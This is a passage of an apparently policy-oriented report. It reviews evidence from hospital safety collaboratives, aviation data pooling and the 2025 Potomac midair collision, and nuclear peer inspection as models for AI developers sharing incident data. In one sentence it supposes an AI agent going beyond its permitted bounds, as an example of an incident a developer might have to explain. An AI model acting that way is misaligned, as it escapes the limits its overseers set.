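Matching Michigan ran from 2009 to 2011 and included nearly every intensive care unit in England. It copied Keystone's precautions and most of its materials, but much less of the contact between hospitals. The table draws on *Explaining Matching Michigan* and, for Keystone's monthly calls, on Dixon-Woods and colleagues.

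| | Keystone | Matching Michigan (adult units) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean infections per 1,000 catheter-days, start | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| Mean infections per 1,000 catheter-days, end | 1.4 | 1.48 |
| Leadership | A university and the state hospital association | A government agency |
| Contact between units | Weekly calls at first, then one or two a month; workshops every six months | Two training days; organisers dropped the calls after poor attendance |
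| Precautions | New to the units as a set | Government policy since 2007 |
| Who counted infections | Leaders asked for infection-control staff from outside the unit | Each unit decided for itself |

The programme may not have caused the 60% fall. Units joined in four groups, one after another, as in a stepped-wedge trial but without the random order, and each new group started at about the rate the previous group had reached after its training. The units still waiting had therefore been improving as fast as the members. Infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care, which the programme did not target, also fell at the same rate.

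The background trend was therefore large enough to explain the entire fall. The programme may still have helped. Its materials were on a public website from the beginning, so the waiting units could use them, and some may have tried harder because their turn was coming. Even so, the figures show no clear benefit to England from joining.

Researchers who visited 17 of the participating units found that the programme had transformed one and strengthened existing efforts in five. Staff in the other 11 gave it little credit. Many thought they had already solved the problem, and others feared the government would use their figures to shame them. Units from different hospitals did not meet again after the training days.

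The English programme is therefore weaker evidence about collaboratives than its size suggests. It combined measurement, comparison and training with very little joint work, and its hospitals started with half of Michigan's infection rate. Its failure to improve on the existing trend is consistent with Dixon-Woods's theory that the community mattered, but equally consistent with the simpler explanation that English hospitals had already made the easy improvements.

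Catheter infections were also too rare for most English units to learn much from their own records. An average unit logged about 180 catheter-days a month, so at two infections per 1,000 catheter-days, it would expect roughly one infection every three months. In any given month, almost two thirds of units reported none, and some took their low numbers as proof that they had nothing to change. Units could tell whether care was getting safer only by looking at the pooled figures.

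Pooling does not fix poor detection, however. Outside reviewers checked the records of 17 volunteer units and agreed with 94% of their decisions about which positive blood tests were catheter infections. But some of these units took eight times as many blood tests as others for the same number of patient-days, and a unit can't report an infection it never tests for. The programme also led to a collaboration, founded in 2011, to build a standard national system for counting these infections, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*.

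### Newborn units assigned at random

Two trials in newborn care come closer to isolating the effect of joint work. Horbar and colleagues (2004) randomised 114 newborn intensive care units in the Vermont Oxford Network, a registry that sends hospitals confidential comparisons of their results. A random half also received a collaborative programme with feedback on their own practice, reviews of the evidence, a workshop and continuing support. The trial therefore compared benchmark reports alone with benchmark reports plus joint work, which the Michigan surgical study could only approximate.

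The programme aimed to get units to give surfactant sooner. Surfactant keeps the lungs of very premature babies from collapsing, and it works best soon after birth. In the collaborative units, 55% of babies received it in the delivery room, against 18% in the other units, and the median time to the first dose was 21 minutes instead of 78. Rates of death and collapsed lungs did not differ significantly between the groups. The comparison units also gave surfactant, typically about an hour later, so there may have been little room for earlier treatment to improve outcomes.

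Walsh and colleagues (2007) tested whether centres improve by copying the best performers. In a US research network, they identified the three centres where the most babies weighing under 1,250 grams survived without chronic lung disease. They randomly chose half of the other 14 centres and helped them adopt the best centres' practices. Those centres changed their care, for example by aiming for lower oxygen levels in the babies' blood, but their babies were no more likely than the comparison group's to survive without chronic lung disease.

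With only 14 centres, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Its result still casts some doubt on collaboratives, because Michigan's surgeons relied on the same method. The visible differences between hospitals may not explain why the best one does well. It may have more experienced nurses or patients who are healthier in ways the data miss, or it may just have been lucky for a few years. Keystone avoided this problem by starting with precautions already backed by strong evidence. AI developers who pooled their incident data would face the same problem as the newborn units whenever they could see which company had the fewest failures but not why.

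### Reviews of collaboratives, and a controlled gallbladder programme

Reviews of the whole field are more favourable than the newborn trials. Wells and colleagues (2018) found 64 adequately designed evaluations, 83% of which reported an improvement on at least one main measure. A study with several measures can meet that standard easily, and a faster treatment counts the same as a life saved. *High-quality health systems in the Sustainable Development Goals era*, a 2018 commission report, describes the improvements in systematic reviews as modest. They were clearest where the task was straightforward and hospitals had fallen well short of known good practice. Catheter infections fit that description very well. The commission judged the evidence from poorer countries to be low quality.

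Newer work, including the 2020 review by Zamboni and colleagues, hasn't changed the overall conclusion much. McGowan and colleagues still called the evidence mixed in 2023, even though they include leaders of the Michigan surgical programme, who have good reason to think well of collaboratives.

A British programme to speed up gallbladder surgery had a good evaluation, though not a randomised one. Gallstones can cause repeated emergencies, and national guidance recommends early surgery for many patients admitted with them, but hospitals often send these patients home to wait. In *Effectiveness of a quality improvement collaborative in reducing time to surgery*, Bamber, Stephens and colleagues (2019) studied 12 hospitals in England and Wales that tried to operate within eight days of an emergency admission. The hospital teams met four times, held webinars between meetings and received monthly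 feedback on their own data, and the organisers visited each hospital.

| Share of emergency gallstone patients who had surgery within eight days | Before | During the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 12 collaborative hospitals | 9.4% | 14.6% |
| Other hospitals in England and Wales | 14.2% | 15.3% |

After allowing for the national trend, the members' rate was 45% higher than it would otherwise have been (95% confidence interval 29% to 62%). That means about 350 more patients had early surgery, out of almost 8,000 admissions. The figures come from national hospital records, so the result does not depend on what the members chose to report.

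The study's main weakness is how the hospitals were selected. Twenty-nine applied, and the organisers picked 13 that could commit staff time and had room to improve. Choosing poor performers can produce regression to the mean, but the baseline covered more than two years, so a single bad quarter can't explain the gain. One hospital dropped out after nine months, and Bamber and colleagues moved it to the comparison group, which slightly favours the collaborative. The study also can't separate the effect of the joint work from that of the motivation that led the chosen hospitals to apply.

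Eight of the 12 hospitals improved significantly. The most successful reserved theatre time for emergency gallbladder patients and assigned someone to track them through the hospital. In the least successful, surgeons and managers often disagreed about whether early surgery was worth the effort, and sharing data did not resolve the disagreement.

The programme sped up treatment, and there are good medical reasons to expect fewer emergencies as a result. But Bamber and colleagues had no national data on readmissions, and they did not check whether other patients waited longer because gallbladder patients were using the theatre time.

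## Children's hospitals that agreed not to compete on safety

Children's hospitals in the United States and Canada have built a network that is closer to the permanent pool of incident data AI developers would need than the gallbladder programme was, with its 12 hospitals and single aim. The network, Solutions for Patient Safety, has 153 members that report several kinds of harm every month. It began among hospitals that openly competed.

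### How eight rivals in Ohio came to share

The network formed because Ohio's government announced that hospitals would have to publish their results on a set of safety measures, none of which suited children. Lyren recounts in *Act Like a Child Learning from Pediatric Patient Safety* that the heads of the state's eight children's hospitals persuaded the government to accept measures designed for children. In return, they promised to work together to eliminate the harms those measures counted. Lyren is the network's chief medical officer, so this is an insider's account, but it suggests that the prospect of bad public scores can push rivals to work together.

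The hospitals started in January 2009 with three rules, listed in WTOP's *Patient Safety in Children's Hospitals* (2015): they would not compete on patient safety, they would be completely open about safety data, and every member had to both teach and learn. The first rule applied only to safety. Two of the founders are 400 yards apart in Cleveland, and Lyren says they still compete hard for patients and staff.

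The hospitals also needed a change in state law to protect their reviews of one another's cases. The network's president says they would probably have failed without the change (Children's Hospitals' Solutions for Patient Safety, *Ohio-Based International Children's Hospitals' Patient Safety Effort That Is Saving Lives*).

According to Lyren, surgical infections and harm from medicines in Ohio each fell by more than half within two years. A federal contract then paid for expansion. HealthExec's *Ohio childrens hospital network homes in on patient safety* reports that leaders of 34 children's hospitals attended the launch and that the federal programme was funding 26 such networks. Members also pay an annual fee. *Improved Data Sharing Drives Dramatic Decrease in Hospital-Acquired Conditions* (2017), from Cincinnati Children's, says the hospital supplied the network's staff, including its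 data staff. So, as in Michigan, the other members let a fellow member's employees handle their results.

### What members submit, and how a practice spreads

Each month, members report their rates of harm, using standard definitions, and how often staff followed the agreed practices. They regularly get back comparisons with their peers. Lyren found that hospitals shared data on following the practices fairly easily, but sharing their rates of harm took more courage.

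An annual report names the hospitals with the best rates for each kind of harm, gives the rates, and lists people to contact. Michigan's written reports, by contrast, hid the names of other hospitals. Lyren does not mention a matching list of the worst performers. When the network began, no member published its outcomes on its own website, but private sharing has since led dozens to do so.

The practices come in *bundles*, short sets of precautions that staff should take every time. The network requires members to adopt them and originally aimed to cut a defined set of harms by 40% in two years, according to *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*. For example, *Venous Thromboembolism (VTE), Non-CVC Bundle*, from Children's Hospitals' Solutions for Patient Safety, covers blood clots. It sets out the evidence for each precaution, how to detect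 a clot, and how to measure whether staff comply. The pooled data helped show the need for a clot bundle. Members had counted 951 clots in 2015, about 16% of all the serious harm in the network.

The network's work on breathing tubes shows how it develops a bundle when nobody yet knows what works. A tube that comes out by accident can stop a child's heart. Many people told Lyren that these accidents were unavoidable because a few millimetres separate a good position from a dangerous one in a premature baby. In late 2016, about two dozen hospitals volunteered to test precautions. They turned the results into a standard, which other members adopted and refined. The network's rate fell from 1.1 accidents per 100 days of ventilation to about 0.4.

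Some members later tested adding a structured meeting about each high-risk baby in newborn units. The doctor, the nurses, the respiratory therapist and a parent all had to take part, and accidents fell by another 20%. Neither this result nor the earlier one had a comparison group. Still, having volunteers try each precaution before everyone else adopts it is a better method than copying whatever the best hospital does, which failed in the American trial of newborn centres.

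### Which harms fell faster than the trend

The network's first large study looked very favourable. *Children's hospitals' solutions for patient safety collaborative impact on hospital-acquired harm* (Lyren, Brilli and Zieker, 2017) compared three years of results from 33 volunteer hospitals with the 12 months before. Eight of nine common harms fell, by between 9% and 71%. Among the 21 hospitals that also worked on their safety culture, the mean monthly rate of serious safety events (errors in care that badly hurt a patient) fell by 32%, and the rolling 12-month average fell by 50%.

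The study had no comparison hospitals outside the network, and hospitals in general were getting safer. *Priorities for Pediatric Patient Safety Research* (2019) cites national figures showing that harms of this type fell by 17% between 2010 and 2014, and by a further 8% in the next two years. Those figures cover different patients and a different mix of harms, so they can't be subtracted from the network's results, but they show that the background trend was substantial.

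Coffey and colleagues (2022), in *JAMA Pediatrics*, tried to separate the two. They studied 99 member hospitals from one year before each joined to three years after. Of these, 73 joined in 2012 or 2013 and 26 between 2014 and 2016. For each harm, they estimated the trend before a hospital joined, any sudden change when it joined, and any change in the trend afterwards. If infections were already falling by 1% a month, only a faster fall counted in the network's favour. The staggered dates help because a national event in 2014, for example, would affect some hospitals before they joined and others well after.

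Three of the eight harms they studied improved by more than the trend. The table compares these with the simple declines that Lyren reports for the network and, for urinary and surgical infections, with those in *Don't just do it*, a review of research on infection prevention.

| Harm | Simple before-and-after fall | Improvement beyond the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Falls causing moderate or worse injury | 82% | Yes, at once on joining |
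| Bloodstream infections from central catheters | 23% | Yes, at once on joining |
| Harm from medicines | Over 50% (Ohio only, first two years) | Yes, a steeper monthly decline |
| Infections from urinary catheters | 57% | None shown |
| Surgical infections | 17% | None shown |

Urinary infections fell by more than twice as much as bloodstream infections, but only bloodstream infections fell detectably faster than before. So the size of a drop didn't reliably show whether the network had caused it.

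The improvements in three of the eight harms were probably not due to luck. Coffey and colleagues tested two kinds of change for each harm, or 16 changes in all. If the network had no effect and the tests were independent, chance would produce three or more significant improvements less than 1% of the time. The true figure is somewhat higher because the same hospitals supplied all the data, so the tests are not fully independent. The network may also have affected the other five harms without the study detecting it, since one year of earlier data is little from which to estimate a trend.

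Timing is a more serious weakness, because nearly three quarters of the hospitals joined within the same two years, while the federal programme was paying other networks to reduce many of the same harms. The effect of a national push in those years would be hard to tell apart from the effect of joining. The early group also improved more than the late one. Perhaps more motivated hospitals joined first, or perhaps the latecomers had already adopted the published bundles and had less room to improve, in which case the study understates the network's effect.

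The network has interpreted the result generously. Children's Hospitals' Solutions for Patient Safety (2022) announced that the result supported calling the federal programme "highly effective", while Coffey and colleagues advised some caution about crediting the network with all the improvement. The same caution applies to Lyren's figure of 33,000 children spared from harm by the network, because the trend-adjusted study supports a clear gain for only some harms. Lyren acknowledges that the three most common serious harms still affect over 1,000 children a month in member hospitals.

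Members also received comparative reports, bundles, training and meetings as a single package. The evidence suggests that this package worked better than carrying on as before, but it cannot show how much a benchmark report alone would have achieved.

### What the law protects

Ohio's law covered one state, but hospitals across the country rely on the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The Act grants *legal privilege* to certain safety material, which means opponents in a lawsuit generally cannot obtain it or use it as evidence. To get this protection, a hospital has to work with a *patient safety organisation* (PSO), a body that collects and analyses safety reports from hospitals and other providers under contract. According to HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), AHRQ certifies PSOs, which may be private or public but cannot be insurers or regulators.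 The Act thus keeps the pooled material away from insurers and regulators, the parties hospitals have most reason to fear apart from patients' lawyers.

The privilege covers reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for and sends to its PSO, as well as the PSO's own analyses. It excludes medical records, bills and other original records. A family whose child received the wrong drug can still obtain the chart, but usually not the hospital's confidential analysis of why the error happened.

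Courts have exposed documents that serve two purposes. HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) traces the main rulings:

- An Illinois appeal court protected a pharmacy's incident reports in 2012.
- Kentucky's Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the Act does not protect reports a hospital writes to comply with state law, and Florida's came to a similar conclusion in 2017. The US Supreme Court declined to review either case.
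- In a second Kentucky case, in 2016, the court held that documents a hospital creates solely for its PSO are privileged.

Federal guidance in 2016 was much the same as the second Kentucky ruling, so a hospital can't shield a report that the state requires by sending a copy to its PSO. This is reasonable, since otherwise any hospital could hide its mandatory reports, but each new duty to report to government also reduces what privilege can cover.

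Many hospitals work with patient safety organizations (PSOs), but their participation has been shallow. In HHS OIG's 2018 survey, 59% of general hospitals worked with a PSO, and 97% of those found it valuable. Four fifths said the feedback had helped prevent harm, though nobody checked this against outcomes. Among hospitals that did not work with a PSO, 97% gave overlap with other safety work as a reason, and nearly three quarters cited doubts about the legal protection.

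Most pooling happened within individual PSOs. The Act also set up a national network of databases to combine their reports, but of the 44 PSOs that said they worked with hospitals in 2023, only three had sent it anything in 2022. The network received about 200,000 reports that year, while one PSO told HHS OIG that it collects 500,000 a year. The network accepts reports in only one format, which about half of the 44 PSOs use, often in modified versions. Some hospitals fear that the government would punish them for what they submit, and AHRQ has no power to make PSOs contribute. Experts also told HHS OIG that the resulting analyses were too general to be very useful. In March 2026, HHS OIG closed two of its four recommendations, including one to clarify how the network protects and uses reports. The other two remain open.

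Privilege seems to encourage discussion more than written reporting. Many PSOs hold protected meetings where staff from different hospitals discuss what went wrong, and one told HHS OIG that its membership had quadrupled since it began holding these meetings. Members who hesitated to submit a written report would still describe the event at a meeting.

Children's hospitals also exchange detailed cases through a PSO that is separate from Solutions for Patient Safety. *The Child Health PSO at 10 Years* reports that it has 61 member hospitals, of which 53% were highly engaged in 2020, short of a 60% target. Burrus, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *Factors Related to Serious Safety Events*, analysed 830 events from the pool and found that the most common contributing factor was staff not understanding how a situation was developing. They also report that serious events fell among the hospitals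 that shared cases, but again there was no comparison group. Privilege probably matters more for the PSO than for the larger network, because a detailed account could help a family win a lawsuit, whereas a monthly infection rate reveals little about any one child.

### How far these hospitals are rivals

The two Cleveland hospitals compete with each other, but most pairs of members do not. Families rarely choose between hospitals in Toronto and San Diego, so a hospital can usually teach another member without losing patients to it. Six frontier AI developers, by contrast, all compete with one another for the same customers worldwide. The hospital network could recruit distant members with little to lose, but an AI pool would have to start with direct rivals. The Cleveland hospitals did join, which is encouraging, but neither Lyren nor Coffey and colleagues report separate results for members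 that share a city.

Most American children's hospitals are also non-profit. They need income and compete for market share, but they have no shareholders who gain when a competitor has a bad year. Doctors and nurses share a professional duty to patients that extends beyond their employer, and Lyren recalls that the executives' fears faded once the people who cared for children met. Safety staff at AI companies may well feel a similar duty, but their employers have more to protect. A hospital that explains how it secures a breathing tube reveals almost nothing of commercial value, while a developer that explains why its agent went beyond its permitted bounds may have to reveal how it trained the model or what its next product can do.

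AI developers could easily copy the pledge, since they would give up only one kind of competition, but the circumstances of Ohio's hospitals would be harder to reproduce. The government was about to publish measures the hospitals considered wrong, the legislature was willing to protect their discussions, and they had outside money to pay for the work.

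## Airlines: pooled flight data, and a collision that the data foreshadowed

American aviation had legal protection for its safety reports about thirty years before Ohio's children's hospitals asked for similar protection. Airlines, unions, manufacturers and the regulator have since pooled data from almost every commercial flight in the country. Singapore has cited aviation as a model for sharing AI incidents. Supporters of the pool often cite an 83% fall in the risk of dying on a US airline flight. But in January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, at a place where government systems had recorded close encounters for years.

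### From a pilot's report to a joint fix

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, so pilots who admit mistakes to the FAA risk being punished by it. In 1976 the FAA and the space agency NASA therefore created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics report to NASA in confidence. The FAA may not use these reports in enforcement. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates crashes, describes how NASA's analysts handle the reports. They alert the industry to urgent hazards, merge reports of the same event, remove identifying details and publish the result in a searchable database. They also code the reports with a single set of categories, which AI incident archives still lack.

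Airlines also run their own programmes. In the Aviation Safety Action Program, a committee of managers, union representatives and FAA staff reviews each employee's report. If the committee accepts the report, nobody can use it as grounds for discipline, and the law keeps it from the public. The committee rejects reports that are late or too vague to assess. Protection also doesn't cover deliberate violations, gross negligence, falsification, or events that appear to involve crime, alcohol or drugs.

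Many airlines also analyse the data their aircraft record on every flight, looking for events such as collision alarms. This catches problems that the crew missed or chose not to report. AI developers that log what their agents do already have comparable data.

Since 2007, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) database has pooled airlines' reports and flight data with the FAA's radar and controller reports. MITRE, a non-profit research contractor, acts as the trusted third party, removing identifying details and sending members aggregate results. Membership grew from 42 organisations in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. Only members that contribute can use the confidential data, which discourages free-riding. Each airline can compare its own record with those of other carriers, which gives it a kind of benchmark report. However, PSA Airlines, a regional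 carrier, told the NTSB that new data took three to six months to appear.

Outsiders see very little of the ASIAS data. The NTSB can request data only in connection with specific airline accidents, and it needs the ASIAS board's approval both to get the data and to publish them. ASIAS does not examine individual events, but members can ask for an aggregate analysis prompted by one.

The joint work happens mainly in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). Like the Ohio hospital network, CAST began when the industry organised itself while the government was preparing to step in. After a run of fatal crashes, the White House set up a safety commission in August 1996. The following January, the airlines' trade association, Boeing and a pilots' union formed a joint safety team (Bozin, *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*). In February the commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate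 by 80% within ten years (Matthews, 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). The FAA and the industry founded CAST later that year.

CAST's members choose hazards, agree on fixes, and use ASIAS data to check whether the fixes work. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes adopting the fixes as voluntary, but FAA inspectors check that each airline has considered the risks CAST identified, and may watch an airline more closely if it hasn't. Staff from different companies also meet twice a year at a closed conference called InfoShare, which more than 800 people attend.

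The FAA illustrates the whole process with cockpit alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Pilots reported that these alarms sometimes went off when there was no danger, and that they were starting to take the alarms less seriously. ASIAS analysts worked out which conditions triggered the false alarms, CAST agreed on two fixes, and reports of false alarms fell.

A single airline could easily have missed this pattern. The evidence that the fixes worked is weak, because the FAA gives no figures and a fall in reports could be partly due to pilots growing tired of filing them.

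### The 83% fall in fatality risk

The FAA says the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but does not show the calculation or say which years it averaged. It presumably used CAST's usual unit, the full planeload equivalent. An accident that kills everyone on board counts as one planeload, and an accident that kills a quarter of them counts as 0.25. Dividing the total by the number of flights gives the chance of dying on a flight chosen at random.

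The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents in those 23 years, which add up to 13.9 planeloads, or about 0.6 a year. With totals this small, a single crash can change the result a great deal. If risk fell from six planeloads to one over periods with equal numbers of flights, the fall would be 83%. One more crash with no survivors in the second period would make it 67%.

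The choice of measure also matters. The same FAA page reports that deaths per 100 million passengers fell 95% over two decades. *Measure for Measure* (Barnett, 2007) notes that experts disagree on how to measure the risk of flying, and that newspapers, Boeing and the NTSB have used different rates. None of these rates is wrong, but an organisation that can choose its measure and starting year will usually find an impressive figure.

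Flying was also getting safer worldwide. MIT News reports Barnett's figures of one death per 1.3 million passenger boardings in 1988–1997, one per 2.7 million in 1998–2007, and one per 7.9 million in 2008–2017. According to MIT's *Study*, the risk has fallen by about 7% a year, which halves it every decade. If the US had followed that trend from 1998 to 2008, about 50% of the original risk would have remained. The FAA's figure implies that 17% remained. US risk therefore appears to have fallen much faster than the worldwide trend, though the comparison mixes two measures, and the world total includes American flights. Other countries may also have copied American fixes, which would make the trend a poor estimate of what would have happened without CAST.

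Even if the 83% figure is right, the pooled database can't have produced much of the fall, because ASIAS started in 2007, a year before the period ended. CAST had adopted more than 100 fixes by 2018, and only the last 22 came from ASIAS data. The fall is better evidence for joint work by rivals than for pooling confidential data, but it is weak evidence for either, because almost every US airline was covered and there were few non-members to compare.

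The FAA itself also credits new aircraft and regulation for the safety gains. Technology is a strong rival explanation for the decline in one of the deadliest kinds of accident, in which pilots fly a sound aircraft into the ground. AeroSafety World (2009) reported that no aircraft with a working modern terrain alarm had ever crashed this way. The alarm works whether or not the airline shares data. But CAST may have sped up its adoption, and pooling later helped pilots keep trusting it, so the effects of the alarm and of pooling are hard to separate. The magazine's publisher, the Flight Safety Foundation, also hoped that its own campaign, which had distributed 40,000 training kits, had helped reduce landing accidents.

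### Learning from accidents and from near misses

Research on individual airlines better shows what firms learn from one another. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied US airlines from 1983 to 1997 and measured learning by whether an airline's later accident and incident rates fell. Accident rates were generally lower after accidents with varied causes than after accidents with similar causes. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that variety makes an airline search more widely for explanations instead of simply blaming the pilot. If so, pooling should help, because the members of a pool together see more kinds of failure than any one of them does.

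An earlier version, Haunschild's *Learning from Complexity* (2000), found that this depended on the type of airline. Specialist airlines learned from the variety in their own accidents, while airlines with broader operations learned from others' experience and from better technology. Frontier developers seem closer to the broader airlines because their models do many kinds of work, though the comparison is loose.

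Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, asked whether airlines could keep improving once accidents had become rare. They found that airlines improved after both their own accidents and those of other airlines. Near misses had the same effect only when they showed obvious signs of serious danger, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). Madsen worried that airlines would overlook near misses that seemed harmless.

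Regression to the mean could explain some of the improvement after an airline's own accidents, but not the improvement after a competitor's. Much of that learning also happened without a confidential pool, because US crash investigations are public and any airline can read about another's accident. Public investigations are neither benchmarks nor collaboratives, and they may account for much of what airlines learn from accidents. A pool mainly adds near misses, which airlines find hardest to learn from.

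### Close encounters near Reagan National Airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines jet about to land on runway 33 at Reagan National Airport collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4, an FAA helicopter route along the river's east bank with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the bank would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner on a normal approach to runway 33, and even closer if it strayed over the water. Controllers routinely relied on helicopter pilots to see the airliners and stay clear of them.

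Seven sets of records, all described by the NTSB, could have warned somebody. They overlap, so the counts can't be added together.

| Record | Period | Close encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport | Who had access before the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar data analysed by ASIAS | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, of which 85 were within 1,500 and 200 feet | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
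| Radar data in a second FAA system | Jan 2018–Feb 2025 | 348 within 500 feet, on Routes 1 and 4 | FAA air traffic staff |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | The pilot's airline, ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
| NASA's database | 1988–2024 | 33 | Anyone |
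| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 | The Army |

The figure of 15,214 became famous, but it is easy to misread as a count of near misses. Two aircraft a nautical mile apart may be in no danger at all, and these encounters occurred in 1.6% of the airport's commercial flights. The 85 closest encounters, about two a month, are a better guide to the danger. (It is a coincidence that pilots also filed 85 reports.)

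In March 2025 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time" (FlightGlobal). According to the final report, the counts came from radar. That makes the failure look worse, because the FAA didn't need voluntary reports to have the information.

The written reports were harder to use. Pilots filed 16,116 reports related to the airport in under five years, and only about one in 190 described a close call between an airplane and a helicopter. But some of those were very clear. One pilot described approaching runway 33 and swerving at about 400 feet above the ground to avoid a helicopter.

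### Why the route stayed where it was

Comparative figures had given false reassurance. One measure ASIAS tracked was how often cockpit collision alarms issued commands to climb or descend. Between 2020 and early 2025, the rate was 13.9 per 10,000 flights near Reagan National, compared with 21.7 nationally. But the alarms do not issue these commands below about 900 feet, to avoid dangerous manoeuvres near the ground, and the helicopters by runway 33 were supposed to fly at 200 feet or lower. ASIAS had identified some risk near bridges farther from the airport, but this measure could not detect the risk at the most dangerous place. Its comparisons of airports also combined all traffic, which hid the particular problem with helicopters.

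The radar data did cover low altitudes, but nobody routinely used it to count close encounters. Price (2026) told the NTSB's board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter. FAA software picked out 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, even though pilots and controllers were reporting close calls. Homendy (2026) explains in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. A helicopter pilot who had promised to keep an airliner in sight could come dangerously close to it without breaking a rule.

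PSA Airlines contributed to the ASIAS pool and reviewed its data every month, but it had no access to the radar counts and never identified a heightened risk of collision with helicopters.

The Army was not a member, and it did not monitor flight data from its helicopters. An Army official said this was because the Pentagon had required a monitoring programme without funding it. The data would have been alarming, since half of the helicopter flights in a 13-month sample on the northern part of Route 4 exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

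Helicopter operators usually didn't know they had set off an airliner's collision alarm, because no procedure required anyone to tell them. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. This is only one case, but it suggests that notifying operators would have achieved something the pool had not. An AI pool limited to developers could have the same gap if the customers who deploy the models, or the companies whose systems the models reach, never learned about their part in an incident.

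Some controllers at the airport recognised the danger. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided near runway 33 in 2013, their working group proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach, and it raised the idea again in later years. One member recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of government continuity or security, but the NTSB found no record of the proposals or of any reply.

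In 2022 the group made a more modest request, based on the FAA's own radar analysis, for three warning areas on the helicopter chart, including one over the future crash site. The FAA's charting office refused because "hotspot" was a term for hazards on the ground. FAA rules also required annual reviews of the route, but the agency could not produce evidence of any.

The controllers had therefore done most of what a collaborative is supposed to do, but they had no authority to change the route. The FAA had that authority, but it also ran the control tower and oversaw the data pool, so no independent body with full access to the data could press it to make the change. The NTSB named the FAA's failure to evaluate available data and act on recommendations as part of the probable cause.

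Fear also played a role. A former quality specialist at the tower told investigators that managers often discouraged reporting because reports made the tower look bad, and that she had suffered retaliation for raising concerns. The formal protections for reports apparently did not protect her from her managers.

The case also fits Madsen and colleagues' finding about near misses that look harmless. Thousands of encounters had ended safely, and Homendy argues that each one made controllers more confident that pilots would stay clear of other aircraft. The tower also had the false-alarm problem that ASIAS had helped reduce in cockpits. A 2007 study by Allendoerfer and colleagues, which Homendy cites, estimated that more than 80% of controllers' conflict alerts are nuisance alerts. In the half hour before the collision, the conflict alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions.

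The collision shows that a pool with excellent data can miss a hazard for years. The FAA removed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, about six weeks after the crash and nearly twelve years after the near miss that first led controllers to ask for a change. One collision does not prove that pooling fails, because the crashes that pooling prevents leave no accidents to investigate.

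The NTSB now wants the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, promptly notify everyone involved in one, and publish a database of encounters and their locations. The database would make part of the pool public. That seems sensible, because pilots need confidentiality before they will admit mistakes, but radar counts don't require anyone to come forward. AI developers could similarly publish counts of incidents that their systems detect automatically while keeping employees' accounts of them confidential.

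## Nuclear power, chemicals and offshore oil: joint programmes with and without sanctions

American nuclear operators have a common body that can press its members to change, whereas no outside body could press the FAA to move the helicopter route. Chemical companies began with a much weaker programme. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, a presidential commission urged offshore oil companies to adapt the nuclear model. The three industries differ most in what happens to a firm that joins and then changes nothing.

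### Inspections by peers, and grades for chief executives

In 1979 a reactor core at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted. The official inquiry told the industry to set and police its own standards, and two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). An accident at any one plant could turn the public against all the utilities. Yet before 1979 each had operated in isolation, according to *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the first in-depth account of what followed the accident.

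*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) describes how INPO inspected nuclear plants. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. About a third of each 20-person team were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the site's data, two weeks at the plant, and one or two weeks on its report. It examined both the equipment and how people worked, and watched operators in simulator exercises.

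INPO posts useful lessons from inspections on a private website, without naming the plant. It also gathers operating data from plants abroad through the World Association of Nuclear Operators, according to Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026). The industry formed that association after the Chernobyl accident, as INPO's Jeff Place recalls in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

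INPO shares the grades much less widely. Once a year, its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and shows them every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. In 2011 about 40% of sites had a 1, slightly more had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. INPO had not given a 5, which leads to a shutdown, since the late 1980s. An executive whose site gets a 4 has to explain why at the meeting. At the conference dinner, INPO names and congratulates only the sites with a 1.

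This is a benchmark report that includes names, and the people who see it control the budgets. Michigan's surgeons also had to explain poor results to their peers, but they usually couldn't hire more nurses. A chief executive can replace a plant's managers, and other utilities may offer to lend staff to a struggling plant.

### The insurer and the regulator

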